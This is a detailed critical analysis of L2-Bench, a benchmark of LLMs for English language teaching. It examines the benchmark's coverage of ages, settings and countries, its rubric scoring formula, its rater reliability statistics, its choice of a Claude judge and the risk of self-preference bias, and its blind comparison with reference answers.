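L2-Bench has four pre-primary tasks. Edgell and colleagues kept this group small on purpose and left it out of their scores by age, so a company that makes an English app for four-year-olds will learn almost nothing from the benchmark about its users. Primary classes have 106 tasks, which is enough for a rough average but only about nine for each of the 12 competencies. Edgell and colleagues do not publish a similar breakdown by CEFR level, though the released tasks have level labels that anyone can count.

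Only about a quarter of the tasks clearly specify the level of resources. The setting is well-resourced in 15.1% of tasks, mixed in 6.6% and low-resource in 3.9% (39 tasks). Low-resource settings are the least common of the three, though teachers in poor schools may have the most to gain from a free lesson planner.

The 39 low-resource tasks are too few to reveal a real disadvantage of two or three points for poor schools. The published margins of error imply that scores for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the original test, vary from task to task by about 11 percentage points. If they vary as much within each setting, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 4 points between the low-resource tasks and the 151 well-resourced ones. For Magistral Small, the weakest model, the gap could be closer to 8 points.

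Coverage by country is broad but thin. More than 90% of the tasks name or imply a country, and Edgell and colleagues count 121 countries. The team weighted its choice of countries by population, number of English learners and existing English proficiency. The 70 most frequent countries account for 86.9% of these tasks, which leaves two or three tasks for each of the others. This range guards well against a benchmark set only in places like Madrid or Tokyo, but two or three tasks are far too few to show how well a model serves teachers in any one of the less frequent countries.

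The experienced educators who checked the tasks lived in 45 countries, so at least 76 of the 121 countries in the tasks had no checker living there. Tasks set in those countries may contain details that a local teacher would find odd, such as a class of 12 where 60 is normal.

### Why tags cannot isolate the effect of age or setting

Every task has labels, so a user can select all the tasks for primary classes, or all those with poor internet access, and compute a model's average score on them. A school can use these averages to see how a model performs on requests like its own, but they are much weaker evidence of why the model does better on one group of tasks than on another.

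The primary and adult tasks differ not only in the learners' age but also in the requests, the levels, the countries and the people asking. Adults are more likely than seven-year-olds to write to a chatbot themselves, so the adult group probably has more requests from learners, which cover different competencies from teachers' requests. If a model scored five points lower on the primary tasks, the cause might be the children's age, the mix of competencies or the weights in the rubric.

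An analyst can try to correct for such differences statistically, but the benchmark is small for that purpose. Six age groups, six CEFR levels and 12 competencies make 432 combinations, so 1,000 tasks average just over two per combination, even before accounting for class size or equipment.

A paired design avoids most of this. The test writer changes a single detail in a request, such as whether the classroom has a projector, and keeps every other word the same. The model answers both versions. Any consistent difference between the answers, beyond the random variation between repeated answers to the same request, must come from the changed detail.

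Pairs also need fewer tasks. The difference between the average scores of two groups of *n* unrelated tasks has a variance of 2σ²/*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores in each group. With pairs the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*, where ρ is the correlation between the scores on the two versions. A request that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other, so ρ should be well above zero. If it were 0.7, pairs would need only 30% as many tasks for the same precision. At that correlation, rewriting the 151 well-resourced tasks for schools with scarce resources would reduce the gap that chance could produce for Claude Opus 4.7 from about 4 points to a little over 1.

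*Learning Context Matters* (Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues, 2026) compared the teaching strategies that LLMs chose with and without information about an invented learner. The information covered who the learner was, what they were trying to understand and how they were engaging with the material. Subject experts set the standard for which choices were appropriate. The information clearly changed the models' choices but did not reliably make them suitable for the learner.

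Because of this finding, a paired test needs expert judgement as well as a comparison of the two answers. For example, a model told that the learners are in a primary class might add cartoon animals to a grammar lecture, which changes the answer without adapting it to the children. Hatchett and colleagues studied tutoring systems in general, so their result suggests a possible problem in language teaching but does not measure it. Their comparison of context-aware and context-blind conditions also shows only the combined effect of the contextual information, while a language teacher would want to know which details the model used.

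*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) has a tighter design, though its purpose was to test whether a model can answer exam questions as an average American student would. The researchers gave the same questions with and without an instruction to act as an average student in grade 4, 8 or 12. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so a change in the model's accuracy shows the effect of that instruction. A test of language teaching could use this method by asking for the same reading exercise at A2, B1 and B2, with no other change to the prompt.

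Pairs can also test details that should make little difference. Suppose a teacher asks for ten sentences to practise the past tense with a B1 class, once for a school in Germany and once for a school in Senegal. The names and places in the sentences could reasonably differ, but the difficulty should not. If the sentences for Senegal were easier, the model would be treating the country as a sign of low ability, and averages across different tasks would probably not reveal this.

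Some factors cannot be changed on their own. A class of seven-year-olds differs from a class of adults in literacy and interests as well as age, and a C1 pre-primary class is very unlikely. Writers would have to choose changes that keep the request believable, such as 12 students instead of 35. Each version would also need its own expert check and often its own reference answer. L2-Bench's conditional weights would have to be suspended for these tasks. If the points for age rose from 2 to 10 when "adults" became "eight-year-olds", the two scores would differ even if the model had adapted well.

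Task writers could start with the 112 tasks that have minimal context. They could add the age, level and setting to each one and mark the answers to both versions against the same rubric. This would show how much a model's answers improve when a teacher describes the class.

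## How is an open-ended answer turned into a score?

L2-Bench scores a lesson plan as a percentage by having an LLM judge answer many small yes-or-no questions about it, one at a time. The rubrics averaged about 18 of these questions across the 48 tasks that Edgell and colleagues used to choose their judge. Nine models each answered all 1,000 tasks three times, so the published results are based on roughly half a million verdicts.

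### Three layers of criteria

Each rubric combines universal criteria, such as whether an answer suits the learners' age, with consensus criteria and task criteria. The 72 consensus criteria are attached to sub-competencies, and each task is scored on those for the sub-competencies it is labelled with. Knight's example for feedback tasks is that the answer should include explanations, models or hints that the learner can use to improve. Task criteria cover the details of a single request. If a consensus criterion is that a lesson practises its target language, the task criterion specifies what that language is.

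The shared criteria apply the same standard to every lesson plan, and the task criteria cover details that a general list would miss. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical answers, also combines shared and task-specific criteria.

Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The guidelines give 10 points for something essential, 5 for something important but not central, and 2 for something nice to have. An answer loses between 2 and 10 points for a fault, depending on severity. For example, a task set in a Muslim community might have a criterion that deducts points for references to eating pork.

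The layers are supposed to be independent, so that an answer doesn't earn credit twice for the same quality, but this is hard to achieve. In the sample task about a B1 lesson on AI in music, 8 points depend on whether the plan's structure suits the students' level, age and background. Another 8 depend on whether the activities will engage them, which is partly a matter of difficulty, and 2 more on whether the language suits B1. A plan that is much too hard could fail all three criteria and lose 18 of the 68 points. That may be a fair penalty for such a serious mistake, but it results from overlap between the criteria rather than a decision to make level worth 18 points.

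### How models and experts write the tasks

The process for creating tasks is modeled on textbook publishing. Experts in language teaching write a few sample tasks by hand, along with templates for producing more. Anthropic's Claude models then draft new tasks, task criteria and reference answers. Experts correct the drafts and can send an item back to the model for another draft. A separate expert approves the finished item, and the team publishes it in a numbered release.

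The team works in batches of up to 144 items, 12 for each competency. It uses what the experts learn from one batch in the templates for the next, and gives the model approved items as examples.

People need criteria to write a good reference answer, but writing the answer often changes their minds about the criteria. Edgell and colleagues call this "criteria drift". To limit it, they settled the universal and consensus criteria before generating any task criteria. They then designed each reference answer to earn the highest possible score on its own rubric.

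Rubrics written by models can be less reliable than those written by people. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons between answers, in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised the judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The survey also warns that a poor rubric can be worse than none.

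L2-Bench is less exposed to this problem because models draft only the task criteria. These account for 18 of the 68 points in the music lesson and 15 of the 40 in the sample task about speaking anxiety. Its exposure also depends on how heavily the experts rewrote the drafts, which Edgell and colleagues do not quantify.

The judge and the model that came first in the results are both Claude models. Edgell and colleagues argue that the judge has little room to favor Claude's style because it checks one criterion at a time against a concrete expert answer. However, a Claude model wrote the first draft of that answer, and some of its style may have survived the editing, which weakens the argument.

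### One verdict at a time

For each criterion, the judge receives the task, the reference answer, the answer under test and the wording of that criterion. According to the instructions, the reference answer is a guide and other approaches may be valid. The judge must reply only "true" or "false". The published instructions do not include the criterion's weight or the rest of the rubric.

Edgell and Kennedy chose this arrangement because answering one narrow question is easier than grading a whole lesson plan. They also expected it to reduce, though not remove, LLM judges' preference for longer answers.

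They give two reasons for marking each criterion pass or fail instead of rating it from 1 to 5. First, it is difficult to train people or models to separate neighbouring points on a scale. Two teachers may agree that the timings in a plan are slightly rushed, but one gives a 3 and the other a 4. Second, people mark faster and more consistently with pass or fail, which makes it easier to check the judge against them.

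*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out research and write reports, supports grading each criterion as pass or fail. It measured agreement between human graders and LLM judges on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.57 when graders could give partial credit, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when they could only pass or fail each criterion. Part of the improvement comes from chance, because two graders are more likely to agree by luck when they have two options instead of three.

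Rating scales can also work reasonably well if they are short. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that people and models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on a scale from 0 to 10. Because it only compared rating scales with each other, it is weak evidence against pass-or-fail grading. Agreement was highest where graders had fairly objective cues, which lesson plans rarely provide.

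Pass-or-fail grading hides how badly an answer missed a criterion. If a teacher has 45 minutes, a plan that needs 55 and a plan that needs 90 may both fail on timing and lose the same 6 points, even though the first needs a small cut and the second needs rewriting. Total scores still vary a good deal from answer to answer when there are about 18 criteria.

### The formula

The score for one answer is:

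**score = (*P* − *N*) ÷ *T*, or zero if the result is negative**

*P* is the total points for the positive criteria the answer meets, *N* is the total penalties it incurs, and *T* is the total points for all the positive criteria in the rubric. The benchmark reports the result as a percentage. A model's overall score is the average across tasks, and every task counts equally regardless of how many points its rubric contains.

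*T* excludes penalties so that a blank reply doesn't earn points for avoiding faults.

The lowest reported score is zero, so some bad answers score the same as a blank reply. An answer to the anxious learner that failed every positive criterion and was also culturally offensive would get −10 out of 40, or −25%, which the benchmark reports as 0%. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, uses nearly the same formula but keeps negative scores because it treats a wrong answer with added fabrications as misleading, not merely unhelpful. The same reasoning applies to language teaching, since a learner may believe a misleading answer.

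The formula works only if "true" means that the fault is present for every criterion with negative points. Most negative criteria follow this rule. For example, one is that the response is not appropriate for the available resources, so "true" correctly deducts points.

One criterion for conversation partners breaks the rule, because it is worth −7 points but describes good behavior: "Does not include teacher explanations or rationales for its response". If a model stays in role as a waiter, a judge that takes this wording literally would answer "true", and the model would lose 7 points. On a rubric with 60 positive points, that is nearly 12 percentage points. Edgell and colleagues do not say whether the scoring software corrects for the wording. Models did relatively badly at conversation, and this criterion could be part of the reason, so anyone who relies on those scores should check how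 the released code handles it.

### Scoring a lesson plan

The published rubric for the music lesson has ten positive criteria.

| Criterion | Layer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Is a complete 45-minute lesson plan | Task | 10 |
| Uses the text about AI and music | Task | 8 |
| Follows a recognised pattern, such as presentation, practice, production | Consensus | 5 |
| Activities build towards the learning goal | Consensus | 6 |
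| Clear structure that suits the students | Consensus | 8 |
| Realistic timings | Consensus | 6 |
| Activities likely to engage the students | Consensus | 8 |
| Language suits the CEFR level | Universal | 2 |
| Suits other learner characteristics | Universal | 5 |
| Suits the learning context | Universal | 10 |
| **Total** | | **68** |

Suppose that a plan meets every criterion except the one on timing. It earns 62 of the 68 points, or 91%.

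Suppose the same request comes from a school with few resources, and the model writes an excellent plan that requires a tablet for every student. The published rubric has no penalty for this because the teacher's message does not mention equipment. Under the universal criteria, the plan would lose 10 points, leaving 58 out of 68, or 85%. That is almost the same as the average score of Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in the original test, although the teacher might not be able to use the plan at all. The plan could lose more points, because it might also fail the criterion on learning context.

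As described earlier, the 10 points for the learning context are an error and should be 5, because the task is labelled "partial". Besides the age criterion, the published rubric leaves out the universal criterion on the purpose of the course and five of the ten consensus criteria for choosing and ordering activities. Correcting the error and adding the missing criteria at their published weights for a general English course would raise the rubric's positive points from 68 to 104.

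| Fault in an otherwise perfect plan | Score out of 68 | Score out of 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic timings (6 points lost) | 91.2% | 94.2% |
| Needs equipment that a poor school lacks (−10) | 85.3% | 90.4% |
| Makes the same mistake in a well-equipped school (−5) | 92.6% | 95.2% |

The same fault lowers a score less when the rubric is longer. A 10-point penalty takes 25 percentage points off the score for the anxious learner's question, which has 40 positive points, but fewer than 10 off the score for the full lesson plan. The difference comes from how many positive criteria apply, regardless of how much damage the fault does.

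### Scoring an answer to an anxious learner

The learner in the other sample task panics when speaking English and asks why. The rubric gives 8 points for explaining the panic, 7 for suggesting ways to manage it, 7 for showing empathy, 5 for helping the learner see that they can succeed, and 4 for helping them manage their own learning. The remaining 9 points depend on whether the language suits the learner's level. An answer that is unsuitable for the learner's culture loses 10 points.

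| What is wrong with the answer | Points out of 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shows no empathy | 33 | 82.5% |
| Never explains why the panic happens | 32 | 80% |
| Uses language unsuited to the learner's level | 31 | 77.5% |
| Is culturally offensive | 30 | 75% |
| Shows no empathy and uses unsuitable language | 24 | 60% |

The offensive answer scores only 2.5 percentage points lower than one with unsuitable language, and 15 points higher than one that is both cold and hard to read. These gaps seem unlikely to match the harm, because a learner who struggles with a few difficult words can ask for a simpler version, while one who feels insulted may not come back.

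A cruel answer might score even higher than the offensive one. Suppose the model tells the learner that panicking is childish, then gives a clear explanation and useful advice. It would lose the 7 points for empathy but would probably still get 82.5%. The final list of universal criteria penalizes cultural offence, for example about food, holidays or norms of behaviour, but not insults in general.

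An earlier version of the benchmark handled this better. Its rubrics, which Edgell and Kennedy published in March 2026, took off 10 points for content likely to offend, upset or shock learners or teachers, and 5 for sensitive content that needs a teacher's guidance. Task writers can still add such a penalty to an individual rubric, but the published rubric for this task has none.

### Do the weights reflect harm?

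Weighting criteria by importance is sensible, because a wrong answer can outscore a correct one when every criterion counts the same. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which two models are asked for the capital of France. One answers correctly, and the other answers wrongly but adds a heading and a friendly closing line. The wrong answer scores higher because it meets two trivial criteria, while the correct answer meets only the essential one.

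L2-Bench's weights make this less likely but do not rule it out. The anxious learner asked why the panic happens. An answer that never explains this but does everything else gets 80%. An answer that explains it well, but shows no empathy and does nothing to build the learner's confidence, gets 70%. Some teachers would agree with that ranking because warmth matters a lot to a nervous learner, while others would say the first answer ignored the question.

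Edgell and colleagues based the weights on experts' views of how important each criterion is, not on evidence about what harms learners. The practitioners who later checked the tasks rated whether each rubric was adequate as a whole, not whether to deduct 7 points or 10 for a particular fault. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists nine common faults in rubrics, including badly set weights and criteria that repeat each other.

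L2-Bench's guidelines state only that penalties should grow with severity, so two task writers could give the same fault −4 and −9. Clearer definitions of the penalty levels would help. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, uses a scale from −3 to +3 and reserves −3 for errors that make an answer actively harmful, deeply unethical or completely invalid in its reasoning.

Even with well-chosen weights, the formula would have a deeper problem because it lets good qualities make up for bad ones. Useful advice on breathing and practice earns 7 points whether or not the same answer insults the learner, but in real life the insult might stop the learner from following the advice.

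### Why penalties almost vanish from the average

Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that most L2-Bench rubrics contain few negative criteria and that models rarely trigger them, so penalties have little effect on the overall score. A model can therefore do very well on the benchmark while occasionally making a serious mistake. They repeat the warning in the post that announced the dataset.

Rare offensive answers have little effect on a model's average score. If a model gave a culturally offensive answer in one task out of every 100, and each one lowered that task's score by 25 percentage points, as in the anxiety example, its average would fall by only 0.25 points. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.4 points higher than GPT 5.4, which came second. Offensive answers alone would close that gap only if Claude gave one in about every 18 tasks, and a school would surely stop using it long before they became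 that frequent.

A stricter rule would give zero to any answer that incurs a 10-point penalty. This would reflect the idea that some faults make the rest of an answer irrelevant, but the score would depend heavily on single verdicts from an imperfect judge. If the judge wrongly reported such a fault in 2% of answers, a model with an average of 85% would lose about 1.7 points, which is more than the gap between the top two models.

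Serious faults are better reported separately from the average score. Edgell and colleagues do this in part by publishing how often each model broke the negative universal criteria, and Knight and Edgell report that all nine models broke some of them. The team considers how best to present these faults an open question and plans a separate benchmark for safeguarding. A rate is also easier for a school to act on. If 500 learners each ask one question every school day and one answer in 100 is offensive, the school can expect about five offensive answers a day, whereas a drop of 0.25 points in an average would probably go unnoticed.

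## Can the tasks and the grading be trusted?

A score of 85% on L2-Bench is informative only if the tasks resemble real requests, the rubrics reward what good teachers value, and the LLM judge grades roughly as those teachers would. The L2-Bench team asked two groups of people to rate the tasks and rubrics, then compared the judge's verdicts with the second group's.

### Two rounds of ratings

In the 2025 pilot at the University of Birmingham, 39 postgraduates in eight teams rated 325 tasks from 1 to 5 on whether the task was an authentic teaching scenario and whether its criteria could distinguish a good answer from a poor one. Thirty-two raters were international students who spoke English as an L2, but only eight had taught before. Edgell and Kennedy say they chose the group mainly because it was available. The teams gave only 43% of the possible ratings, and they skipped ratings most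 often in specialised areas such as evaluating a learner's performance.

For the second study, in March 2026, Edgell and colleagues recruited people whose work was much closer to teaching. They invited 367 practitioners from a panel of teachers, outside professional networks and the publisher's own staff, and 241 took part. The team then removed 20 who had rushed or shown signs of cheating. Of the 221 who remained, about 86% had at least ten years' experience in education and nearly two-thirds were teaching classes at the time.

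| | Pilot, 2025 | Practitioner study, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 39 postgraduates at one university | 221 practitioners in 45 countries |
| Tasks rated | 325 | 474 |
| Ratings | 1,128 | 1,447 |
| Authenticity of the tasks | 4.24 out of 5 | 4.42 out of 5 |
| Adequacy of the criteria | 3.93 out of 5 | 4.18 out of 5 |

Thirty-five of the practitioners had a possible conflict of interest because they worked for Oxford University Press, which owns the benchmark. They gave the lowest authenticity ratings, averaging 4.28, compared with 4.42 from the teacher panel and 4.52 from the outside practitioners.

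Both averages in the March study beat the team's targets of 4.0 for authenticity and 3.5 for the criteria. These targets were easy to meet because Edgell and Kennedy set them after the pilot, when students had already given 4.24 and 3.93. The revised rubrics could have scored clearly worse than the old ones and still passed. Edgell and colleagues also do not report including any deliberately unrealistic tasks or weak rubrics, so it is hard to know how low these raters would have scored a bad task.

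The study was also much smaller than planned. Edgell and Kennedy wanted about 710 practitioners, with five people rating each of 1,300 tasks. The team sampled 504 tasks, got ratings for 474, and reached three raters on only 60%. More than half of the 1,000 released tasks therefore have no practitioner rating. The sample is still good evidence that a typical task is realistic, because the team drew it at random within each competency and produced all the tasks in the same way. But it doesn't show which of the unrated tasks are bad. When Edgell and colleagues released the dataset, they described it as "validated by more than 200 experienced educators", which readers could easily take to mean that educators had validated every task.

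The ratings of the criteria also varied by competency, and in the pilot they were lowest for presenting language points (3.69) and giving feedback (3.77). These are two of the areas where learners who use a model directly depend most on its answers.

### Why 89.8% agreement is weaker than it sounds

In the March study, 145 practitioners also marked an answer against its rubric, passing or failing each criterion. Two practitioners marking the same criterion gave the same verdict 89.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.362 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By the thresholds that Edgell and colleagues cite, anything below 0.667 is unreliable.

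The two figures are compatible because practitioners passed nearly everything. Alpha is calculated as:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

The observed disagreement was 10.2% and alpha was 0.362, so the disagreement expected by chance must have been about 16%. This happens when about 91% of all verdicts are passes. Edgell and colleagues do not publish the pass rate, but this estimate allows a rough reconstruction of 1,000 pairs of verdicts.

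| Two practitioners mark the same criterion | What happened | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass it | 861 | 832 |
| One passes it, the other fails it | 102 | 160 |
| Both fail it | 37 | 8 |

Most of the agreement came from pairs of practitioners both passing an answer on a criterion that almost every answer passes. When one practitioner failed an answer on a criterion, a second failed it only about 42% of the time, though that is well above the 9% expected by chance. So when an experienced teacher says the timings in a lesson plan are unrealistic, a colleague will disagree more often than not.

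In the pilot, alpha was −0.01, so the students agreed no more than chance would predict. The higher figure of 0.362 doesn't show that experienced practitioners solved this problem, because it is for pass-or-fail verdicts on answers, while the pilot's alpha is for ratings from 1 to 5 of how adequate the criteria were. The March ratings of adequacy are comparable with the pilot's, but Edgell and colleagues report only that agreement on them was not strong.

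Edgell and Kennedy put more weight on another statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether scores on different tasks rise and fall together. It was 0.95 in the pilot, which they took as early evidence that the tasks measure a single underlying ability. The evidence is weak, because a rater who is generous with every task produces the same pattern. The team also filled in missing ratings, about half of the total, with averages, which they acknowledge may have raised the figure. In March, alpha was 0.53 for authenticity and 0.61 for the criteria, below the target of 0.70. On the team's own scale, these values are "poor" and "questionable".

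### Do raters make mistakes, or do teachers differ?

One L2-Bench criterion requires feedback to cover only the areas that matter most for the learner's goal, and teachers could disagree about whether an answer meets it. Suppose a learner writes "Yesterday I go to the market and buyed two bread", and the model corrects only the two verbs. One teacher might pass the answer because the lesson was about the past tense, while another might fail it because it leaves "two bread" uncorrected and the learner needs to be able to ask for bread.

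One explanation for the disagreement is noise. The second teacher may have been tired, or may have missed a line that described the lesson. The practitioners also had only slides and a 20-minute recording as training, and ticked a box to confirm that they had looked at them, whereas the students in the pilot had five hours of training in person. If the disagreement is noise, more training and more raters per answer would reduce it.

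The other explanation, which Edgell and colleagues strongly favor, is that the two teachers hold different and defensible views about how much to correct. They treat disagreement as information about how complex teaching is, and argue that practitioners recognise the same quality but differ in how strictly they rate it. As evidence, they report that 27% to 33% of the variation in the 1-to-5 ratings came from some raters being consistently stricter than others. They take the remaining variation as a sign that raters shared a sense of quality, but this does not follow, because it combines real differences between tasks with random error, and their statistical model cannot separate the two. Edgell and Kennedy had planned a model with a separate term for each task, which would have helped to separate them.

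A strict rater also doesn't necessarily have a different philosophy of teaching. If disagreements reflected teaching traditions, we would expect groups of practitioners to differ. Edgell and colleagues compared raters by recruitment source, experience and region, and found only very small differences. This is good news for the benchmark, but it makes different traditions a less convincing explanation for the disagreements. Teachers within each group may still hold different beliefs about fluency and accuracy, which the team did not ask about.

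Teachers could mark the same answers again a month later, without seeing their earlier verdicts, to help show why they disagree. If each teacher's verdicts stayed the same, the disagreement would reflect real differences of opinion, but if they changed, some of it would be noise. The team did not report a test like this.

Noise mostly cancels out over thousands of verdicts, but differences of opinion do not. The team checked the judge against the majority vote, so the model with the best feedback score could give feedback that teachers would reject at a school where they hold the minority view on error correction.

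### Choosing the judge

Edgell and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 as judges on 48 tasks, four from each competency. Each judge used three sets of instructions to mark the same answers that practitioners had marked. The first set included the reference answer and the second left it out. The third included the reference answer and worked examples to follow, and asked the judge to write out its reasoning.

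The judges agreed with people most when they had the reference answer and gave only a verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.719 with the reference answer and 0.664 without it. All three judges did worse when they had to reason in writing, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa fell to 0.561.

The team then tested whether judges give the same verdict twice. Each judge marked 76 criteria from five tasks three times.

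| Judge, using the reference answer | Agreement with people (kappa) | Criteria with the same verdict all three times | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.746 | 94.7% | $0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (chosen) | 0.719 | 100% | $0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 97.4% | $0.004 |

Edgell and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge for its balance of agreement, stability and cost. DeepSeek was cheaper and slightly better on agreement, so the choice rested mainly on stability. The stability test covered only 76 criteria, and a judge that changes its verdict on 4% of criteria would still have about a 5% chance of showing no changes in a test that size. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that passed every answer would be perfectly stable.

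Unstable verdicts help show what confuses a judge. Edgell and colleagues sorted 101 cases in which three runs disagreed. In 41 of them, the answer was on the borderline between pass and fail. Practitioners also mentioned this problem in their comments, so some of the human disagreement probably comes from forcing a yes or no onto a matter of degree. Another 21 cases came from ambiguous criteria, and 11 came from confusion over negatives, a reason to worry about the negatively worded conversation criterion described in the previous section.

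Edgell and colleagues report two different kappas for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model they chose as judge. The main text gives 0.746, but the appendix gives 0.719 and lists 0.746 for DeepSeek V3.2. The appendix is probably right, because the section on choosing the judge also gives 0.719 and ranks Sonnet second for agreement with people. The difference is small, and both values count as "substantial" agreement on the usual scale.

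The other figures in the main text are harder to explain. They include an accuracy of 92.3% and together imply a kappa of about 0.84, which matches neither version. The appendix gives the same 92.3% as the rate at which the Claude and DeepSeek judges agreed with each other, also on 326 criteria, so one of the results may have been put in the wrong place. The calculations below use the appendix figures.

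### How often does the judge pass what people failed?

Edgell and Kennedy argue that a judge's worst mistake is to pass a poor answer, because learners may then receive it. A judge that is too strict only creates extra work for a human reviewer. Their target is for the judge to catch at least 80% of failures.

The appendix gives Sonnet an accuracy of 90.2%, a precision of 0.935 and a recall of 0.938. These figures make sense only if "positive" means a pass, so that precision is the share of the judge's passes that people agreed with, and recall is the share of people's passes that the judge matched. If "positive" meant a fail, the three figures would imply that practitioners had failed 77% of the criteria, which is very unlikely when they passed most of what they saw. In their methods, Edgell and colleagues define recall as the share of failures that the judge catches, so the 0.938 is not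 comparable with the target, although it is far higher.

On that reading, we can calculate how 1,000 verdicts would divide. The split is derived from rounded figures, but it reproduces the published kappa almost exactly.

| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it |
|---|---|---|
| People pass it | 723 | 48 |
| People fail it | 50 | 179 |

People marked 229 of the 1,000 criteria as failed. The judge passed 50 of those, about one in five, so it caught 78% of failures, just short of the target. The sample contained only about 75 failed criteria, so the true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 87%. The figures in the main text imply that the judge passed only about one in nine of the criteria that people marked as failed, but those figures are inconsistent with their own kappa.

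These errors have little effect on average scores because the judge also failed 48 criteria that people had passed. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the overall pass rate is almost the same as the human one. An average over a thousand tasks is much more reliable than any single verdict. A teacher who used the same judge to screen worksheets before handing them out would be relying on single verdicts, where errors don't cancel out.

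The judge's errors also make models look more alike than they are. If the judge passes 94% of the criteria that people would pass and 22% of those they would fail, a model that truly meets 90% of its criteria scores about 87%, and one that meets 80% scores about 80%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to about seven. Even flawless answers would average only about 94%. These figures assume that every criterion carries equal weight and that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every model.

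The human ratings are sparse too. Practitioners supplied 1,023 ratings for 443 tasks, an average of 2.3 per task, so the "majority vote" was usually the view of two or three people at most. Only 326 of the 875 criteria in the 48 tasks had practitioner verdicts to match. It is unclear how the team treated criteria on which people split evenly. Dropping them would have made the judge's test easier than normal use. Counting them as fails would help to explain why people passed only 77% of the criteria here, against the 91% implied by the agreement figures.

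### A Claude judge and a Claude winner

Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT 5.4 by only 1.4 points, and another Claude model did the marking. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, define self-preference bias as a model's systematic tendency to favor or disfavor its own output. A Claude judge could therefore mark Claude too high or too low. The bias is hard to measure because a judge that gives its own answers higher marks may be right about them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and Nguyen (2026) found that the measured bias fell substantially when they used a new baseline, whatever the judge's size or accuracy. Earlier measurements may therefore have exaggerated the problem.

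Edgell and colleagues respond to this worry by comparing judges from two model families. The Claude and DeepSeek judges gave the same verdict on 92.3% of the 326 criteria, with a kappa of 0.764. This agreement shows that Claude's verdicts are not peculiar to Claude, but it is weak evidence about favoritism because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the answers. Detecting favoritism would require comparing how a Claude judge treats Claude's answers with how it treats GPT's or Gemini's.

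The two judges' error rates are not evidence of favoritism either. By the same calculation as before, the Claude judge passed about 16 of the roughly 75 criteria that people had marked as failed in Claude's answers, and the DeepSeek judge passed about 14. A difference of two verdicts is too small to interpret.

A very small bias in the grading could account for Claude's 1.4-point lead. The judge would only have to wrongly pass between one and two extra criteria in every 100 for Claude, and the two judges disagreed on nearly eight in 100. To detect a bias of that size, practitioners would have to mark roughly 3,800 criteria for each of the two models, or about 210 answers each. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps between the leading models may be no larger than the grading errors, and that their published margins of error leave out those errors. But favoritism could not plausibly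 explain Claude's lead of nearly 35 points over the weakest model.

Scores for single competencies are less reliable. Edgell and colleagues ranked 11 competencies by pass rate, and the Claude judge's ranking correlated only weakly with the DeepSeek judge's (0.196, where 1 means identical order). They explain that the pass rates were all high and close together, so tiny differences changed the order. This is plausible, since each competency had only about 30 criteria in the test, many fewer than in the full benchmark. But nobody has yet shown that a judge from another model family would find the same strengths and weaknesses.

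Edgell and Kennedy had planned to test for this bias with published methods, but the final version leaves a full audit for later. As part of that audit, a second judge could mark all 27,000 answers in the original test for about $80 at the published cost, using the scoring software from the dataset release. The audit would also need practitioners to mark answers from several families of models. Paying them would be expensive, but it is the only way to find out which judge is right when two disagree.

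### The blind comparison

The March study also included a blind test in which practitioners saw two unlabeled answers to the same task, in random order, and chose the better one. One was the L2-Bench reference answer and the other came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team aimed for practitioners to choose the reference answer about 70% of the time. Over 1,402 comparisons, they chose it 51.3% of the time. The margin of error is under three points, so the result was clearly below the target.

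Practitioners showed a clear preference in only one of the 12 competencies, managing social and emotional needs, where they chose the reference answer in 64 of 100 comparisons. Edgell and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004 and conclude that practitioners can detect differences in quality when a task needs sensitivity to people.

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if practitioners had no real preference. For 64 out of 100, an exact calculation that counts uneven splits in both directions, as the published table does, gives about 0.007 instead of the published 0.004. The difference matters because the team ran 12 of these tests, and with more tests a striking result becomes more likely by luck. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042. The published value is just below that threshold,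 but 0.007 is above it. If practitioners had no preference in any competency, at least one of the 12 tests would produce a result this extreme about 8% of the time.

The result looks stronger under the test that Edgell and colleagues describe in their methods, which counts only splits in favor of the reference answer. That test gives a p-value of about 0.003, which passes the significance threshold. However, several people judged each pair of answers, so the 100 comparisons are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger than any of these figures reflect. The result is promising and worth repeating with a larger sample of emotional-support tasks.

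The overall tie between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the reference answers is weaker evidence for Knight and Edgell's claim that the top models reach "human-level responses on many tasks" than it would be if human experts had written those answers on their own. As the previous section explained, Claude models drafted them, so the blind test compared a newer Claude model with expert-edited work that began with Claude. Edgell and Kennedy report that Claude Sonnet 4.1 and 4.5 drafted the pilot's tasks, criteria and answers.

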